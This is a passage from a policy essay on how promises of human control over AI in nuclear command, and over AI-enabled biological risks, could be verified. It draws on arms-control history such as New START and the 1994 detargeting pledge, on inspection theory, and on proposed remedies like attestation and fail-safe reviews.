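| Three-state nuclear pledge, 2022 | No | United States, Britain and France in; China and Russia out | "Critical" actions | None | The three repeated it at the UN in 2025 |
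| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | No | United States, Britain and France in; China and Russia out | "Appropriate" care | None; states publish what they choose | One plenary in 2024, little since |
| REAIM summit texts, 2023–2026 | No | United States in the first two, China in the first, Russia in none | "Human control" | None | Fewer states joined in 2026 |
| Lima statement, 2024 | No | United States and China | "Human control" | None | An unwritten understanding in Shenzhen |
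| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | No | United States; China by the American account only | "Major" military actions | None | None yet |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | No | No nuclear-armed state voted for it in committee | "Control and oversight" | Voluntary statements | On the agenda again for autumn 2026 |
| BWC, 1975 | Yes | All five nuclear-weapon states | "Peaceful purposes" | Annual reports that nobody may check; complaints to the Security Council | Working Group talks, still without a verification system |
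| Seoul statement on AI and biological weapons, 2024 | No | United States and Britain in; China and Russia out | "Meaningfully assist" | None | No joint thresholds appeared |
| American DNA screening policy, 2026 | For federally funded buyers | United States only | "Approved" software, until the standards come out | Government tests of suppliers and software | Full force due in October 2027 |

A promise can be binding and still be hard to check. The BWC, the only treaty in the table, gives its parties no right to inspect one another. The American DNA policy is the easiest promise to check, but it is a domestic funding rule that a later president could revoke.

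The undefined terms would make compliance hard to check even if governments allowed inspections. If the United States let Chinese officers into a warning centre and they found a program that merged satellite and radar data, they could not tell whether the Americans had broken the 2022 pledge, because the three allies never specified which actions are "critical" to informing a decision. Better drafting could fix that, but access is harder to secure, and political scientists have tried to explain why states refuse it and why they put off negotiating at all.

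### What else an inspector sees

States arm at great expense even when an agreement to limit arms would leave both sides better off. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider it incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by letting the other side inspect. They argue that states refuse inspections because of what else the inspectors would learn, such as how best to attack the base they are visiting. An agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating without making the inspected state easier to defeat, and sometimes no arrangement can do both.

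In their model, one state might arm in secret. The other watches it and can respond with sanctions, a build-up of its own or war. If the watching state has only its own spies and satellites, an agreement is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save through an agreement, G is how much better off the cheat is if it succeeds than if there were no agreement, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the most the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

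In an invented example, λ = 0.1, S = 6, G = 10, k = 0.1 and the discount is ignored. With no chance of detection, a state expects to lose 0.6 and gain 0.9 by cheating, so it cheats. A 6% chance of detection per period raises the expected loss to about 0.92, and the agreement holds. Even poor monitoring can therefore be enough. If τ is zero and k is almost zero, as may be the case with a secret software change, the promise lasts only when S is at least as large as G. A promise not to let a computer launch missiles may well meet that condition, because few leaders would gain much by breaking it.

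One assumption in Coe and Vaynman's model fits nuclear command badly. They suppose that once a state has succeeded in arming, everyone knows, because the state wants to use its new strength as leverage. That is true of an automated threat of the kind Schwartz and Horowitz describe, which works only if the adversary knows about it. But a government that quietly hands the assessment of warnings to software to save a few minutes gains nothing by announcing the change, and others may never find out. A state that broke a promise of human control in the most dramatic way, by making an automated threat, would therefore more or less reveal the breach itself, and inspectors would be needed mainly to detect undisclosed changes.

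Coe and Vaynman's most instructive case is Iraq in the 1990s. The office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to that office or to Saddam's palaces. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, but Iraq was mostly protecting its leader.

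NC3 is more like that office than a missile base. To confirm that people control nuclear use, an inspector would have to learn who can approve or stop an order, how long they have to decide and how the order reaches the forces. An adversary could use the same facts to forge a warning, jam an order or kill the people who give it. A state that cannot protect its command system may be unable to retaliate, so allowing the inspection would put its deterrent at risk.

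Compliance is harder to check for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 kinds of military technology by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Technology that looks the same in both uses needs closer inspection, and inspecting widely used technology exposes more secrets. Long-range missiles pose little difficulty in either respect, while drones and cyber weapons are difficult in both. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of difficulties the "dead zone", and states have almost never reached agreement on technologies in it.

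AI in NC3 probably belongs in the dead zone too. An inspector would have to distinguish software that advises an officer from software that decides in the officer's place, and the two can look identical. Most American NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, so the inspector would learn a good deal about those forces too.

### Why states wait

Arms control nearly always deals with weapons that somebody already has. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil (2019) attributes this to secrecy. A state with a technological lead hides its work so that rivals cannot copy it, but the secrecy also makes it hard to judge each side's progress. By the time the leader learns that others are catching up, the technology is usually emerging or already in service, and the leader is in a race it cannot win. In a 2026 article on the same question, Canfil calls this predicament the "opacity trap".

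States escape it when the leading state suspects early that its lead will be short. One example in *Can They Control the Weather* (Canfil, 2024) is weather weapons, which the United States seriously researched but, according to Canfil, gave up because the technology might fall into the wrong hands. A 1977 treaty now bans hostile modification of the environment. The BWC fits the theory fairly well, since one argument for giving up American biological weapons in 1969 was that more research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

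In nuclear command, the early stage may already be over. Governments publish little about the AI in their NC3, so each has to guess what the others have. A Chinese planner who assumes that the Americans have automated their analysis of warnings has a reason to do the same. Once both militaries have trained their crews around such software, removing it would be expensive, and a promise to remove it would be much harder to get than ten years earlier. The theory explains less about the launch decision itself, where several states made promises before any state was known to have handed the decision to AI.

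Perry World House argued in November 2026 that the pace of AI development, another common reason given for waiting, is a "frequently overstated" obstacle to diplomacy. In its view, the pace that matters is how fast armed forces can absorb AI, and this is slow enough that an agreement reached now would cover capabilities still in flux for years. It also sees an advantage in AI's commercial origins, because standards and testing practices are already partly public and negotiators can refer to them more easily than to classified programmes. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, worry more about the companies, which they consider capable of altering global security faster than states can design regulations.

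Perry World House's argument is more convincing for nuclear command, where replacing equipment takes decades, than for biological misuse, where a company can release a new model to the public in an afternoon. But the argument is about whether an agreement would stay relevant. Slow adoption does not make a promise easier to check, because a military that takes ten years to adopt a program can still change the program's settings overnight.

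### Missiles that inspectors could count

New START shows how verification can work when the subject is well suited to it. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the two sides also exchanged data and notifications, exhibited new types of weapon, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other national means of monitoring. A joint commission met at least twice a year to deal with disputes.

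In the most important inspections, inspectors chose a missile at the other side's base at short notice and counted its warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the host could cover the warheads to hide their design, provided that their number remained evident. Up to ten of the eighteen inspections allowed each year were of this kind. The inspected side could not know which of its hundreds of missiles the inspectors would choose. If 50 missiles out of 400 carried an extra warhead, ten random checks would have about a 74% chance of finding at least one.

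The treaty also depended on precise definitions, some of them artificial. For example, a heavy bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry. Neither side thought this was accurate, but both could apply the rule and get the same answer.

Covering the warheads got around the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors learned the number of warheads and little else. The negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had found a similar solution. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspections of its own factories on those terms. It later proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, had concluded that their generals were protecting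 themselves from embarrassment more than protecting the country.

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) conclude that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. Coe and Vaynman would reply that the politics is difficult because states have secrets to protect. As long as a state can safely accept only weak inspections, hawks in the rival state can object that those inspections will miss cheating. The 1987 treaty supports both views, since it took both a cleverer inspection plan and a change of mind in Moscow.

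New START's inspections never resumed after the pandemic, for political reasons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* reports that some observers already regarded the treaty as a "zombie" before it expired. The United States later assessed that Russia "may" have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, and inspections might have settled the question. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the treaty's main limits for another year without verification. President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea but apparently did not respond before the treaty expired, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Even that promise would have been easier to check than one about software, because satellites would still have seen the silos and submarines.

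### Software and laboratories

| | New START missile | NC3 software | Biological laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a satellite sees | Silos, submarines and bombers | Nothing useful | A building |
| What an inspector can count | Covered warheads | Almost nothing relevant | Fermenters, stocks and purchases |
| How fast a state could begin a violation | Days for one missile, far longer for a whole force | Minutes | Days or weeks |
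| What a visit gives away | Little, if the host covers the designs | Ways to deceive or disable the command system | Trade secrets and gaps in the country's defences |

Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* notes that arms control has historically relied on things outsiders could observe, such as tests, quantities or use. Outsiders can't tell from a computer's heat or power use whether it waits for an officer's approval. Even if an inspector confirmed that the system required approval, a software update the next day could let it proceed unless an officer cancelled.

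Software can also behave differently during an inspection. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running. Regulators tested the cars in their own laboratories and missed this. The discrepancy emerged after researchers measured emissions on ordinary roads. Inspectors of a warning centre could not run an equivalent test, because the conditions that matter are those of a nuclear attack.

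Reading the code would help with a machine like Perimeter, which followed fixed rules, but much less with a system that has learned from data. Such a system's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. The promise is also about people, and an inspector could confirm that an approval button works and still not know whether any officer has ever refused to press it.

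Laboratories at least contain physical objects, but most of them have nothing to do with weapons. Vaynman and Volpe note that some lethal agents with peaceful uses are microscopic, so an inspector learns nothing from their size and shape. A fermenter is weak evidence of a weapons program because vaccine makers use fermenters too.

Aircraft posed a similar problem between the world wars. The great powers could limit battleships because spies could watch the shipyards and a ship took years to build. But they could not limit air forces this way, since a factory that built airliners could soon be building bombers. Limits would have required inspections, which Britain opposed. Coe and Vaynman quote the Admiralty's fear that inspectors would discover how far British stocks of war material had dwindled. The records of biodefence laboratories may likewise reveal weaknesses that an attacker could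 exploit, by showing which diseases a country cannot yet treat.

Governments could give the job to a neutral inspectorate that reported only whether a state was complying. Coe and Vaynman accept that this could remove the conflict in principle, if both sides believe that the inspectors are impartial and include no spies. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which, as Panda explains, checks that civilian nuclear programmes remain civilian by watching for diverted material. The agency can weigh uranium and notice when a significant quantity is missing. A biological inspectorate could not rely on weighing, because a few bacteria can become a large stock in days. It would have to judge the whole pattern of a laboratory's work, and it would make more mistakes.

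Those mistakes can also discourage compliance, because a state has less reason to comply if it expects to be punished anyway. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their model, but they note that agreements become harder to sustain as false alarms become more common.

### The promise to aim missiles at the sea

Governments have made an uncheckable promise about nuclear command before. On 14 January 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced in Moscow that their strategic missiles would have no targets after 30 May. They said the two countries would stop operating nuclear forces from day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries". The U.S. Government Publishing Office published the text in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*. Britain made a similar arrangement with Russia a month later.

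Detargeting changed data in computers. The Federation of American Scientists explains that three American types of missile held no target information after the agreement. The fourth, the Minuteman III, needed a constant reference to stay aligned, so the Americans set it to points in the open ocean. They could restore the old targets in seconds to minutes, though The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting* suggested that the Minuteman would take longer. Neither account describes any way for the other side to confirm the change, and the newspaper reported that outside observers had not been allowed to do so.

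Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997) summarises the disagreement at the time about what the detargeting agreement was worth. Critics said that nobody could verify it and that it had no practical military significance. Supporters valued it as a sign of better relations and said that a missile launched by accident would no longer hit a strategic target. Bruce Blair, a specialist in command and control, disputed this last point, claiming that Russian missiles launched by accident would automatically revert to their previous targets.

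If Blair was right, the promise made Russians safer from American missiles but did not make Americans safer from Russian ones. Both presidents had announced the same promise, but its value depended on an engineering detail that the public could not check. The American half shows that an unverifiable promise can still do some good, because a missile that goes to the ocean by default is safer even if no one in Moscow believes it is set that way.

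The pledge was worth much less as reassurance. Both countries kept missiles ready to launch within minutes, and in a crisis either could have restored the targets without the other noticing. The promise was also easy to repeat without adding anything. About a week after Clinton and China's president agreed in 1998 to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, the Pentagon said in a briefing that nobody had worked out any details and that American missiles had not been aimed at any country since 1994. The Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting News* reproduces the briefing. In 1997 Yeltsin surprised a NATO ceremony by appearing to promise to remove the warheads from missiles aimed at the alliance, but aides quickly corrected this to another promise about targeting.

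A promise of human control has the same strengths and weaknesses. A government that sets its software to wait for an officer's approval reduces the risk of an accidental war, even if no other government believes it has done so. But this gives an adversary little reassurance, because the government could change the setting in a crisis.

### Partial remedies for nuclear command

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Existing proposals range from agreeing on words to putting cryptographic seals on computers, but none would prove that a state is keeping its promise.

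Agreed definitions of human control would be the least demanding measure. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), Shanahan, a retired American general, thinks the most consequential risks may come from AI that shapes what commanders believe and speeds up their decisions. If he is right, a definition limited to launching weapons would miss much of the risk. A useful definition might therefore require that officers see each sensor's data before any combined score, have a minimum time to assess it, and can stop the process themselves. Agreeing on one would clarify what each side thinks it has promised. A state could still cheat in secret, but it could no longer claim to have misunderstood. The drawback is that a government could use a precise definition to work out exactly how far it can go.

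Published doctrine would show what a government is willing to have its officials read. In the United States, members of Congress can ask why practice differs from policy, and employees can complain or talk to reporters. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to monitor without inspectors, so an American document would probably be better evidence than a Chinese or Russian one. The obvious way to cheat is to keep a second, secret doctrine. In 1982 the Soviet Union publicly promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but East German military records that researchers read after the Cold War suggested that the Warsaw Pact kept planning for early nuclear use.

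The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends that every nuclear-armed state hold fail-safe reviews. These are periodic, independent examinations of how nuclear weapons and related systems might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN. The Initiative argues that AI undermines assumptions that earlier reviews may have relied on, including that systems behave largely as designed and that technicians can test them adequately.

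A government could learn a great deal about itself from such a review, but foreigners would learn only that it had taken place. A government that wanted to cheat could hide a programme from the reviewers or publish a reassuring summary. Still, governments have a selfish reason to conduct the review honestly, because they are the first to suffer if their own systems fail. Reviews would probably improve safety more than anything else proposed, though they would help very little with verification. States that did not want to share the findings could still compare the questions their reviewers had asked.

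Exchanges on testing could provide a little evidence. Panda proposes an exchange among verification experts and recommends preparing the technical work before an agreement is politically possible. The Joint Verification Experiments of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, are a good precedent. The results helped settle a dispute about measuring methods that had since 1974 held up a treaty limiting the size of tests.

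A similar exercise for AI would not need real command systems. Each side could give trained officers the same simulated alarm, tell some of them that a program had confirmed an attack, and report how often they rejected the program's advice when it was wrong. This would show whether the officers could disagree with a machine, which inspecting the software cannot show. A state could cheat by sending its best crew, or by using a training version of the program with safeguards that the operational version lacks. The exercise would still be worth holding, if only because both militaries might learn that their own officers trusted the program too much.

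Incident hotlines, including the channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026, carry only what a government chooses to say, when it chooses to say it. They can prevent a misunderstanding, but a government that is cheating can stay silent or lie, and even honest governments are sometimes slow to report. When India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022, the two countries had military hotlines, yet Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately. India publicly acknowledged the accident only two days later.

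Technical attestation comes closest to verification. A secure chip calculates a short digital fingerprint of the software a computer is running and signs it with a key that only the chip holds. Anyone who has the approved software's fingerprint can check whether the two match. Changing a single line of the program changes the fingerprint, so the other side would learn of an update without reading the code. An article in War on the Rocks describes a related idea for AI development, in which hardware would attest to how it had been used without disclosing the details of a model's training. Like the missile sensor of the 1980s, it would reveal only the fact being checked.

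American NC3 alone comprises about 250 systems, which makes it harder to monitor than a missile factory with a limited number of gates. A state could cheat by attesting to one computer and running the real system on another. Neither side would readily trust a chip made by its adversary, or allow one inside a warning centre. A matching fingerprint also does not show what a program does unless someone trustworthy has examined the program first. Even the timing of updates could help an attacker, since it might reveal when a system was being repaired. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that technology that improves monitoring does not always make arms control easier, because the same information can also be used for spying.

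Governments could also reduce the need for speed instead of restricting the software. In July 2026 Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a European security group, argued for giving leaders more time to decide, according to the network's *Nuclear weapons and emerging technologies programme*. Governments could do that by storing some warheads away from their missiles. Inspectors could count the empty missiles much as they counted warheads under New START. Putting the warheads back would take time, and satellites might see them being moved. A state could cheat by keeping a few spare warheads near the silos, but arming a whole force in secret would be difficult. The United States and Russia have long been unwilling to do this with the missiles they keep on alert, because each fears that the other could rearm first.
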